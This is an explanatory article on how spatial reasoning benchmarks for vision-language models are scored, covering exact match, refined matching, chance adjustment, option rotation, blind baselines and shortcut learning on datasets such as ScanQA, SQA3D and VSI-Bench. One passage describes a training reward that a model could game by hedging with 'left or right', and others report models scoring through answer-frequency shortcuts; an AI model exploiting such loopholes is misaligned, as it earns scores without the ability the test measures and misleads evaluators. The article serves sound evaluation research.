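# Accuracy, F1, BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr, IoU and Chamfer distance: what each measures and where it misleads in spatial reasoning evaluation

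## What spatial reasoning tests ask for and how answers are scored

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how big they are, how far apart they are and how a scene would look from somewhere else. Researchers test it in AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with answers. Most of these models are vision-language models, which take images, video or 3D scans together with text and answer in text. The answer a benchmark treats as correct is the reference (many papers call it the ground truth), and the model's output is the prediction. A score is a rule that compares the two and returns a number.

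Spatial reasoning tests cover a wide range of tasks. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings together nearly 20 datasets with 23 task settings, from basic perception to planning, and doesn't include any tests on 3D scans. The answers vary much less, and most are a letter or short phrase, a number, a sentence, a box or a set of 3D points. The form of the answer largely determines which scores an evaluator can use.

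### One room and five kinds of answer

In an example scene, a viewer stands in the doorway of a living room and looks straight ahead. A table stands in the middle of the room. From the doorway, a chair is to the left of the table and turned towards it, with two metres between their nearest points. An ottoman, a low padded seat without a back, is in front of the table, on the viewer's side. A lamp is behind the table, near a window in the far wall.

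A test could draw on this room in any of these ways:

| Form of answer | Example task and reference | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter or short phrase | Is the chair to the left or the right of the table? *Left* | Accuracy, exact match, F1 |
| Number | How far is the chair from the table, in metres? *2.0* | Mean relative accuracy, or pass and fail within a fixed tolerance |
| Sentence | Describe where the chair is. *The chair is to the left of the table* | BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr, sentence similarity, a judge model |
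| Box | Find the chair to the left of the table. *A box around the chair* | Intersection over union, Acc@0.25, Acc@0.5 |
| Point cloud | Rebuild the shape of the chair. *Points on its surface* | Chamfer distance, earth mover's distance, F-score |

Letters and short phrases are the easiest answers to grade, because a program can check whether the prediction equals the reference. For numbers, exact match is too strict. If a chair is 2 metres from a table, it gives no credit for an answer of 2.1 metres, so evaluators accept errors up to some limit. Sentences are harder still to grade. The usual metrics count the words and word sequences that the prediction shares with the reference. They were developed for machine translation, summarization and image captioning, where spatial relations were not the main concern. A newer option is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer.

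Boxes are the answer format for grounding, the task of locating the object or region that a text refers to. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and reference boxes divided by the total space they cover. Acc@0.5 is the share of predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5. A point cloud is a set of 3D points, often coloured, that represents a shape or scene. Models that reconstruct shapes can output point clouds, and many grounding models take a point cloud of a whole room as input.

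Some of the five forms are much more common than others. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how 28 projects that train models for spatial reasoning evaluate them. Categorical answers (left or right, yes or no, multiple choice) appear in 27 of the projects, measurements in 17 and open-ended answers in only 4. The 17 projects that ask for measurements score them in different ways. Seven use mean relative accuracy, which averages pass or fail over ten tolerances, and five use one fixed tolerance, such as 25% either side of the reference. Some projects also ask for actions, such as a point where a robot should put something down, and check the geometry of the answer or whether the robot completes the task.

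### The datasets that recur

Six datasets appear often in work on these scores. Five are built on ScanNet, a collection of 1,613 colour and depth scans of 806 indoor spaces, and the sixth uses it in part. Results on the six are therefore not fully independent.

Two of the tests consist of questions about scanned rooms. *ScanQA* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2021) has 41,363 questions on 800 scans, such as what colour the office chair next to a certain desk is. The task also requires boxes around the objects that a question concerns. Current vision-language models are usually tested on the validation set of 4,675 questions, as in *Spatial-MLLM* (2025). *SQA3D* (Ma, Yong and colleagues, 2022) has about 33,400 questions on 650 scans. Each comes with a description of where the person asking is and which way they face, for example sitting on the edge of the bed and facing the couch. Answers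 are scored by exact match over a list of 706 candidates.

Three more tests link objects in 3D scans to descriptions. *ScanRefer* (Chen, Chang and Nießner, 2019) contains 51,583 descriptions of 11,046 objects. The model reads a description and returns a 3D box, which is scored by Acc@0.25 and Acc@0.5. Nr3D, introduced in *ReferIt3D* (Achlioptas, Abdelreheem and colleagues, 2020), contains 41,503 descriptions that players produced in a two-person guessing game. It is easier in one respect, because it supplies the true boxes of all objects and the model only has to pick the right one (*Where to Look Matters*, 2026). *Scan2Cap* (Chen, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) reverses the ScanRefer task. The model gets only the scan and must return boxes with a sentence for each, and a sentence earns credit only if its box overlaps the reference box enough.

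The last, VSI-Bench, uses video instead of a scan. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents its more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces; 88 of the videos come from ScanNet. Four of its eight tasks are multiple choice, and the other four require numbers: counts, distances, object sizes and room sizes.

### Why "left" depends on the viewpoint

If the viewer walks to the window and looks back towards the door, the chair is now to the right of the table, the lamp is in front of the table and the ottoman is behind it, although nothing in the room has moved. Someone sitting in the chair would give a third description, with the lamp to the left of the table and the ottoman to the right.

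A word like "left" depends on a coordinate system, called its frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a ball beside a car. The ball is behind the car from the camera's view, to its left from the position of a woman standing in the scene, and to its right by the car's own front and sides. English speakers tend to take the camera's view when nobody specifies one. Hausa speakers apply their own axes to the object unchanged, so a Hausa speaker in the doorway would place the lamp in front of the table. Tamil speakers rotate the axes 180 degrees, which would put the chair on the table's right.

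These differences affect scoring because a benchmark normally stores one reference answer per frame, or only one in total. If the reference is "left", a model that answers "right" may have misjudged the picture, or may have read it correctly but used the other frame. Its accuracy is zero in both cases. Lee and colleagues tested nine vision-language models and found that they lean towards the English convention even in other languages and adapt poorly when a question names a different frame. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) reports that everyday descriptions often leave out the frame, and that existing models then respond inconsistently.

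Dataset builders have dealt with this in different ways. Yang and colleagues write the viewpoint into the question. For our room, one of their templates would produce the question "If I am standing by the table and facing the lamp, is the chair to my left, right or back?" The answer is left, but it would be right if I were facing the ottoman instead. They also discard questions where the object lies too near the boundary between two directions. SQA3D puts the viewpoint into the description that precedes each question. Achlioptas and colleagues report separate results for descriptions that depend on a viewpoint and those that do not. The ReferIt3D benchmark page gives "Facing the couch" with "on your right side" as an example of the first kind and "between the bed and the window" as an example of the second.

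ScanRefer is less explicit about the frame of reference. One of its sample descriptions places a nightstand "on the right of the bed", but the task input is only the scan and the text, not the annotator's viewpoint. People can often resolve such a phrase, since a bed has a head and a foot. Student checkers tried to find each object from its description, and Chen and colleagues dropped 2,823 descriptions that failed this check. The remaining descriptions are therefore usable, but a model still has to guess the frame, and the score doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from a failure to detect the nightstand.

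### Several true answers to one question

Even with the viewpoint fixed, many true statements can describe one arrangement of objects. The simplest case is a pair of converses, such as "the chair is to the left of the table" and "the table is to the right of the chair", which mean the same thing. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lamp behind a sofa, which can also be described as the sofa being in front of the lamp.

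Directions also overlap. Lee and colleagues count an object as in front if it lies anywhere in the half-circle centred on straight ahead, and they define left, right and behind the same way, so an object ahead and to the left is both "in front" and "left". A speaker can also choose a different landmark. *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces a ScanQA question about where a couch is, with four reference answers: "behind tables", "near small table", "against wall" and "behind small round tables". These answers give partly different facts, and a person could add more that are just as true.

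Azuma and colleagues collected at least two answers for every validation and test question, and they added caption scores to exact match because answers to "Where is" questions vary in wording. Even with the extra references, when people answered a sample of the test questions, the best worker matched a reference exactly only 51.6% of the time. This person is unlikely to have misread nearly half of the rooms, so much of the gap probably comes from wording that the references did not include.

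### What moves a score and what leaves it still

One practical way to test any score is to edit the prediction and see whether the score changes. A useful score should change if the edit alters the spatial meaning and stay the same otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "the chair is to the left of the table", as seen from the doorway. A direction swap, which replaces a spatial word with its opposite, produces the false sentence "the chair is to the right of the table". The converse, "the table is to the right of the chair", is true. Both sentences share eight of their nine words with the reference, so counting shared words cannot separate them. Counting pairs of neighbouring words favours the false sentence, which shares six of its eight pairs with the reference, while the true one shares only five.

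IoU is zero whenever the predicted box doesn't overlap the correct one. If a model is asked to box a chair, it can score zero either by boxing the ottoman instead or by placing the box just beside the chair, although the second prediction is much closer to being right.

An evaluator can also test a blind model, which receives the question text but no image, video or 3D input. If it scores nearly as well as the same model with visual input, the questions can be answered largely from habit and word patterns, and the score is a poor measure of visual ability. Yang and colleagues ran this control on VSI-Bench by disabling vision in six of the strongest models they tested.

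Such checks need a score's exact formula, and survey tables often print a shortened one. The metrics table in the survey by Liu and colleagues is a useful overview of the field, with eleven entries that range from accuracy to human evaluation and include a navigation score that weights success by path length. However, several of its formulas leave out parts that matter. It gives BLEU without the length penalty, so the fragment "to the left of" would receive a perfect score against our reference sentence because every run of words in it also occurs there, even though it names neither the chair nor the table. The survey's ROUGE formula divides the length of the longest sequence of words that two sentences share, in order, by the length of only one of them, so padding the other doesn't lower the score.

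Some evaluations compute Chamfer distance, which compares two point clouds, in one direction only. They sum the squared distance from each point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second. If the first cloud is the prediction, a model could return a few points that exactly match points on the seat of a chair and get a distance of zero, even with the legs and back missing. Adding the sum from the reference to the prediction exposes the missing parts. Because the two versions can give different scores, anyone recomputing a published result should start from the evaluation code or the paper that defined the score.

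## Accuracy and exact match

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The scorer gives each of the N questions a 1 if the prediction equals the reference and a 0 if it doesn't, then takes the average:

Accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A model that gets 240 of 400 questions right has an accuracy of 60%. The hard parts are deciding which answers count as matching the reference and knowing what to compare the 60% with.

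### From a reply to a mark

Current models rarely return only an option letter. If asked whether a chair is (A) to the right or (B) to the left of a table, a model might write "A chair stands on the left side, so the answer is B". A program has to extract the B, but a rule that takes the first standalone capital letter would return "A".

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, compared models on eight spatial benchmarks and told the models to put the final answer between two tags. Their program looks between the tags first, then searches for phrases such as "Final answer", and counts the reply as wrong if it finds no answer either way. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, substitutes a random answer when a model gives none. If 20% of a model's replies contain no usable answer, random substitution adds about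 five percentage points to its accuracy on four-option questions.

Extraction also works better for some models than for others. In *ABCD*, which used a general exam without images, the first extraction rule extracted answers from over 95% of most models' replies but only 70–80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a reply for which several rules gave different results. A strict rule found no answer, another found one inside the model's reasoning, and a third wrongly extracted the "C" in a unit as an option letter.

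Limits on reply length can also make accuracy misleading. Cai and colleagues cut replies off at 16,384 tokens (word pieces) and counted the unfinished ones as wrong. Grok-4 often exceeded that limit on SpatialViz, a test of spatial visualization, so its score of 19.4%, below the 25.1% expected from random guessing, is a poor measure of its spatial ability.

After extraction, the program normalises both strings, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so "Left." matches "left". This is nearly always enough for option letters but often not for phrases.

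### Exact match and refined exact match

Exact match (EM) is accuracy that counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer after both strings are normalised. If a question has several references, matching any one of them is enough. Researchers took the score from question answering on ordinary images and applied it to 3D scenes. *3D Question Answering* (2021) adopted it as a good measure for single-word answers and added a second score for longer ones, which made up more than a quarter of the answers in its dataset. Researchers still use EM for SQA3D, as in *3DZip* (2026).

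Under exact match, the answer "on the left" scores zero if the reference is "left". *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023), which presents the LEO model, gives a similar example in which the question is which side of a towel a bathroom curtain is on, and the answer "left" fails because the reference is "left side of towel". Older systems had this problem less often because they chose from a fixed list of answers taken from the dataset, whereas a language model words its answer freely.

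LEO's developers therefore proposed refined exact match. Their code removes all spaces from both strings and accepts the prediction if either string contains the other. "On the left" becomes "ontheleft", which contains "left", so it passes. The second, third and fourth rows below are their examples, and the others apply their rule to new answers.

| Reference | Prediction | Strict | Refined | Is the prediction right? |
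|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | on the left | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 chairs | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| dark brown | brown | 0 | 1 | Roughly |
| table | under table | 0 | 1 | Depends on the scene |
| left | not left | 0 | 1 | No |
| left | left or right | 0 | 1 | No |
| behind | in | 0 | 1 | No |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| next to table | beside table | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The prediction "in" passes when the reference is "behind" because "behind" contains the letters "in". The printed code would even accept an empty prediction, because every Python string contains the empty string. The "table" row is the most worrying for spatial tests. If the reference names only the table, "on table" and "behind table" also pass, and the score no longer depends on the spatial relation.

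The choice of matching rule can change a score a great deal. On ScanQA, LEO scores 24.5% under strict matching and 47.6% under refined matching. On SQA3D it scores 50.0% and 52.4%, probably because most SQA3D references are very short and leave little room for different wording. The 23-point gain on ScanQA must include many correct answers that strict matching rejected, but only a manual check could show how many wrong answers refined matching also accepted. LEO's developers doubted that such a simple fix was enough.

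Some results tables also report EM@10, which counts a question as correct if any of the model's ten best guesses matches. *Embodied Intelligence for 3D Understanding* (2025), a survey, lists the original ScanQA model at 21.05% for EM@1 and 51.23% for EM@10. EM@10 and refined scores should not share a column with strict EM@1 scores.

Some developers also train on these scores. *Scene-R1* (2025) rewards a model with the sum of strict and refined exact match, so a verbatim answer earns two points and a loose match earns one. If the refined part works as in LEO's code, a model that can't tell left from right can always get one point by answering "left or right". Guessing one side earns two points half the time, which is the same average, so the reward doesn't discourage hedging.

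### Chance level and chance-adjusted accuracy

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on two-option questions but well above it on four-option ones. The chance level, r, is the expected accuracy of random guessing. It equals the mean of 1/n over all questions, where n is the number of options in each question.

Wang, Tan and colleagues, in *SITE*, brought a correction for this to spatial testing. SITE is a benchmark of 8,068 multiple-choice questions, most of them from 30 earlier datasets. About 62% of the questions have four options, 20% have two, and the rest have three, five or six, which puts the chance level somewhere between 28% and 31%. Let C be the number of correct answers and G the sum of 1/n over all questions, which is the number a guesser would expect to get right. Chance-adjusted accuracy (CAA) is then

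CAA = (C − G) / (N − G)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N gives the equivalent form (accuracy − r) / (1 − r). A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

Suppose a model gets 60% on two-option questions and 40% on four-option questions. The first result adjusts to (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2 and the second to (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. A model that knows one answer in five and guesses the rest would get both results. This interpretation assumes the model either knows an answer or guesses among all the options. A model that always rules out two of four directions and then guesses gets 50%, which adjusts to 0.33, although it never knows the full answer.

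On a fixed set of questions, CAA ranks models the same way as plain accuracy, because it only shifts and rescales accuracy. It is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. The formula also weights questions unequally, giving 0.75 to a question with four options and 0.5 to one with two. On 100 questions of each kind, a model that gets every two-option question right and guesses on the four-option questions has a CAA of 0.4. Averaging the separate CAAs for the two kinds would give 0.5.

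CAA corrects only for uniform guessing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of tasks about objects built from cubes, and compares models with a "best-constant" baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. In one yes-or-no task, models must determine whether an object has a column above a certain height. The best model gets 90.0%, but the baseline gets 77.0%, which would be a CAA of 0.54, without using any information about the object. CAA also doesn't correct for what a blind model can infer from the wording of the question.

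A negative CAA can result from bad luck on a small sample or from failed extraction, as with Grok-4. In spatial tests, it can also result from a model consistently using the opposite frame of reference, which would give a score of −1 on left-or-right questions.

### Rotating the options

Models can favour an option because of its position. BedBench tested for this by turning a task in which models state how many blocks an object contains into a five-option question with the correct number always third. Accuracy rose by 39 points on average, and one model reached 100% without the images by choosing the third option every time.

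Circular evaluation reduces the effect of a model's preference for one option position. The evaluator asks a question with k options k times, shifting the options by one place each time. Soft scoring counts the share of correct answers over all presentations, while hard scoring gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. A model that always picks C on four-option questions gets 25% under soft scoring and 0% under hard scoring. A random guesser gets all four rotations right on average once in 256 questions ((1/4)⁴), but gets both rotations of a two-option question right once in four, so chance levels under hard scoring still differ within a test that mixes the two types.

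Cai and colleagues compared the strategies for three sizes of GPT-5 on three benchmarks. They left out one group of SITE questions because of the cost. These are the percentages for SITE and for MMSI, a test of reasoning across several images:

| Model | SITE, standard | SITE, soft | SITE, hard | MMSI, standard | MMSI, soft | MMSI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 26.1 |
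| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 61.5 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 | 9.8 |

The models ranked in the same order, so Cai and colleagues concluded that the standard method is enough for a fair comparison at a fraction of the cost. Three sizes of one model are weak evidence for that, because we would expect larger models to score higher under almost any scoring method. The gaps between their scores also changed. On SITE, GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-nano grew from 9 points to 24.

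Every MMSI question has four options, so adjusting the standard scores for chance takes less work than computing the hard scores. The adjusted scores are 22.5, 10.8 and 8.4, fairly close to the hard scores of 26.1, 13.8 and 9.8.

### How much of a gap is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of questions. For an accuracy of 50% on 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that, or 5 points, in each direction.

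Gaps between leading models are often smaller than the margin of error. On the 1,000 questions of MMSI, with the benchmark's own prompt, Cai and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5, 38.3% for Seed-1.6, 38.0% for Gemini-2.5-pro and 37.8% for Grok-4. Each score has a margin of about 3 points, so the last three models can't be reliably ranked. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 4.3 points, which is more than GPT-5's 3.5-point lead over Seed-1.6.

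However, because the models answered the same questions, a more precise test is possible. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If GPT-5 and Seed-1.6 split this way on about 200 questions, the margin of error shrinks to 2.8 points and the lead is convincing, but if they split on 400, the margin is 3.9 points and the lead is no longer convincing. Published tables rarely give this count. BedBench uses a paired bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference between two results each time.

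These formulas also assume that questions are independent. *3DZip* reports that SQA3D's test set has 3,519 questions in 67 scenes, or about 53 per scene. A poor scan or an unusual layout can cause many wrong answers in the same scene. If answers within a scene have a correlation of just 0.05, the 3,519 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy grows from 1.7 points to 3.1. Resampling whole scenes in the bootstrap, instead of single questions, accounts for this correlation.

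### Assumptions that do not fit space

Exact match treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, which usually suits a sum or a date but not a direction. If the reference is "front", then "front-left" is 45 degrees off and "back-right" is 135 degrees off, but both score zero. Liu and colleagues point out that language compresses continuous spatial relations into separate categories. With eight equal sectors, an object 22 degrees to the left of straight ahead is "front" and one at 23 degrees is "front-left", so an error of one degree can reduce the score from one to zero. An evaluator who also reports the angle between the predicted and reference directions can distinguish near misses from reversals.

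The same all-or-nothing rule applies to answers with several parts. One BedBench task asks for the number of blocks of every colour in an object, and one wrong count makes the whole answer wrong. People scored 93.3% and the best model 7.2%. The BedBench paper also measured the size of the errors to check whether strict scoring explained the low scores. Twelve openly available models were off by 0.80 blocks per colour on average, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by always predicting each colour's mean count. The models were bad at counting, which the exact-match score alone could not have shown.

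Accuracy also counts only the stored label as correct. The LEO paper describes a case where the model was asked what is to the right of an organizer in a scanned room. LEO answered "mini fridge" and the reference was "coat rack". Both were on that side, along with a coat, but the answer scored zero. The paper also reports answers that were more accurate than the reference.

Finally, an average over question types can mislead because the types have different chance levels. About a third of SQA3D's test questions start with "Is" or "Are". The survey of 3D question answering lists the model 3D-VisTA at 63.3% on "Is" questions and 34.8% on "What" questions. If the "Is" questions have two possible answers, adjusting for chance lowers the first score to 27%. The "What" score hardly changes, because a random pick from hundreds of candidate answers is almost never right. The model then scores higher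 on "What" questions than on "Is" questions, which can't be seen from its overall score of 48.5%.

### The same questions with and without options

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format matters. They wrote 1,400 questions about photographs of real scenes and asked each one both with four options and as an open question. A judge model graded the open answers, and on a sample of 240 it agreed with the majority of three human graders 88% of the time.

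| Answerer | Four options | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6 | 64.9 | 22.6 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 40.9 | 13.4 |

Across 25 models, the average drop was 23 points. Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple choice alone can overestimate practical spatial ability, but guessing accounts for much of the drop. Suppose a model answers 23% of the open questions correctly, which is roughly the average in their results. If it picks the right option whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses among four options, it will score 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.25, or 42%, on multiple choice. Guessing alone would then produce a 19-point drop.

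By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini should get 56% with options, close to its actual 54%. InternVL3.5-72B should get 42% or 43% but gets 55%, so it seems to gain something from the options beyond lucky guesses, perhaps by ruling out implausible ones. The two models score about the same on multiple choice but are more than 17 points apart on open questions, and adjusting the multiple-choice scores for chance would not have revealed that gap. People also do better with options than guessing predicts. One likely reason is that the options show what kind of answer is expected, such as which frame of reference to use or how much detail to give.

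The paper's appendix identifies spatial navigation as the main source of the gap, with a correlation of 0.99. That finding appears to result from a labelling error. The column of gaps headed "spatial navigation" contains the overall gaps, such as 31.57 for InternVL3.5-72B, so the correlation is close to perfect by construction.

Wasi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose by 11.0 points from 25.6%, and its open-ended accuracy rose by 1.1 points from 34.4%. The same model scores 41.4% and 12.9% in the main results, so the two set-ups must differ. Within the experiment, though, nearly all of the improvement was on multiple-choice questions.

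## What a high accuracy can hide

A model can answer some questions from their wording alone, without a scan of the room. In SQA3D, for example, one question is what on the left lets natural light into the room (the reference answer is "window"), and another is which ebony and ivory instrument stands in front ("piano").

### Scores without visual input

The simplest blind baseline is a trained model tested without its images. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei et al., 2025) reports this baseline for Ego3D-Bench, a set of over 8,600 questions about street scenes that several cameras recorded at once. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro averaged 58.8% with the images and 53.8% without them, where guessing gives about 37.5%. After adjustment for chance, the scores are 0.34 and 0.26. The designers had already left out questions that general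 knowledge can answer, such as those about the size of familiar objects.

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models trained specifically for visual reasoning received plain grey pictures instead of the real images. GThinker still scored 44.17%, well above random guessing. With the real images, only one of the eight models, Vision-G1, beat its base model, by 0.6 points, and Vision-G1 also relied most on the text. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* points to settings in the SpatialEval benchmark where removing the image raises some models' scores.

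Removing the non-text input only at test time can understate how well a model can learn to answer from text alone, because the model was trained with that input. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the SQA3D team), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, compared two ways of withholding the 3D input from LEO on SQA3D. LEO's refined exact match is 52.2% with 3D input and 43.3% when that input is removed at test time. A version fine-tuned on text alone reaches 50.6%.

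*Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four small language models on SQA3D's text. The models scored between 43.9% and 50.0% on strict exact match, against 55.6% for LLaVA-3D, a leading 3D model at the time. *SparseTalk* (Soselia, JaJa and Varshney, 2026) used the simpler method on ScanQA and on MV-ScanQA, which has more questions that need evidence from several viewpoints. The paper's model is a version of SplatTalk, which turns a 3D scene into tokens for a language model.

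| Test and model | Score | Type of blind model | Blind | With 3D input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQA3D, LEO | Refined | Trained on text | 50.6 | 52.2 |
| SQA3D, Chat-Scene | Refined | Trained on text | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| SQA3D, best language model and LLaVA-3D | Strict | Trained on text | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| ScanQA, LEO | Refined | Trained on text | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| ScanQA, SplatTalk | Refined | No visual tokens at test time | 24.6 | 38.5 |
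| MV-ScanQA, SplatTalk | Refined | No visual tokens at test time | 28.8 | 44.5 |

On ScanQA, 3D input seems to add 14 points for SplatTalk and nothing for LEO. Part of this difference probably comes from the type of blind model used as the baseline, though the set-ups differ in other ways too (LEO's developers report a much higher ScanQA score).

### What a blind score proves

A blind score of 50% shows that the text is enough to get half of the answers right, but not that a model with vision used the text to get them. Suppose a blind model gets 50 of 100 questions right and a model with vision gets 56. The gap is six points whether the second model got the same 50 right plus six more, or shared only six right answers with the blind model and got 50 that the blind model missed.

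In figures from Ma and colleagues, LEO with 3D input answered at least 1,700 of SQA3D's 3,519 test questions correctly under either matching rule. Their counts imply that its blind version also got fewer than 1,350 of these right. LEO therefore answered at least 350 questions, a tenth of the test, correctly only with 3D input, although the two scores differ by just 1.6 points. The blind version must have been right on nearly as many that the 3D version missed. These 350 questions don't prove that LEO used the scan, since two blind models from separate training runs would also disagree on some questions. Counting how often two such models disagree would show how much of the disagreement between LEO and its blind version is noise.

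Changing one input at a time gives more direct evidence of which inputs a model uses. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the 3D input, LEO's strict exact match fell from 49.4% to 44.2%, so the 3D input has some effect. When they removed the description of where the person stands and faces, the score was almost unchanged at 49.3%. Without that description, "left" has no fixed meaning in SQA3D, so LEO can hardly have been using the viewpoint to answer, which comparing blind and full scores could not have shown.

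A low blind score does not guarantee that a benchmark tests spatial reasoning. A model cannot know the colour of a chair from the text alone, but naming it takes no spatial reasoning. A model can also use visual shortcuts, such as assuming that whatever looks larger in a photograph is closer.

Soselia and colleagues build the blind result into the score itself. They wanted to know how many of a scene's 32,076 visual tokens a model needs. Their measure, scaled visually attributable performance (SVAP), counts only the questions that the blind model gets wrong:

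SVAP = 100 × S / F

F is the number of these questions that the model gets right with all its tokens, and S is the number it gets right with fewer. With eight tokens chosen by an entropy-based rule, the model keeps 77% of its full score on ScanQA (29.7 against 38.5), but its SVAP is only 17, so most of what the visual input contributed has been lost. However, SVAP leaves out questions that the full model answered using the visual input if the blind model guessed them correctly by luck.

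### Training on the test set

A blind baseline from an existing model shows what that model can already guess, but a later model might learn to guess more. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers measure how much a model can learn to guess before they release a benchmark. They split the test questions at random into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question is scored with a model that never trained on it. The score is the probability the model gives the correct option or, for numerical answers, the mean relative accuracy. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one H200 chip.

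They compare the result with the same model's score before training. CV-Bench has questions about counts, positions, depth and distance in single images. MMMU has exam-style questions that need specialist knowledge, and MMStar has questions selected to require vision.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
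| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test would have missed some of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores close to chance on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench (25.5%) and on MMStar (24.2%). Training then raises those scores by 13.6 and 5.4 points. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B gains almost nothing from training on the other questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from general knowledge.

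The patterns in the two spatial benchmarks are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. Object sizes in VSI-Bench are predictable too. Dishwashers, for instance, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. A simple statistical model that relies almost entirely on the average size of each object type reaches a mean relative accuracy of 61.4% on the size questions. Guessing the same number every time also exploits predictable answers in metrics that score numerical answers.

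One objection is that Qwen2-7B may only have learned to answer in the right format. Before training, many of its CV-Bench answers started with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to about 18.4. Another objection is that random splitting puts questions about the same scene into both the training and test parts. When all questions about a scene are kept in the same part, the VSI-Bench gain is still 17.0 points.

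Models under evaluation often train on questions similar to those in the test, though not on the test answers themselves. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions from other scenes, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. With vision disabled, it rose 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%.

A 20-point gain on VSI-Bench is therefore poor evidence of better spatial reasoning. But shortcuts didn't necessarily produce 18.8 of the 20.4 points, because the model may have learned to work out from the video some answers that it also learned to guess.

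Testing on other benchmarks can show whether a gain in accuracy carries over. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that two models with spatial training, SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B, gained 14.2 and 12.7 points on VSI-Bench, but their scores fell by as much as 7.7 points on three other spatial tests. The paper attributes this to memorized patterns. On one VSI-Bench task, two models without spatial training scored 0.61 and 0.57 when given a simple prior as text, while a model with spatial training scored 0.49.

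### The pruned VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. They wrote separate filters for each question type, using only statistics of the answers. One removes size questions where the object is close to the average size for its kind. Others are based on how often an option or a pair of objects is the answer.

To check that the choice of questions mattered, they also removed 54% of the questions at random. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, random removal left the gap between the scores with and without vision at 12.4 points, while the filters widened it to 16.7. For Cambrian-S, a video model with spatial training, the gap was 19.4 after random removal and 26.0 after filtering. Most other models changed much less:

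| Model | Blind, original | Blind, pruned | Gap, original | Gap, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 46.9 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 44.7 | 32.0 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 32.5 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 32.5 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.0 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

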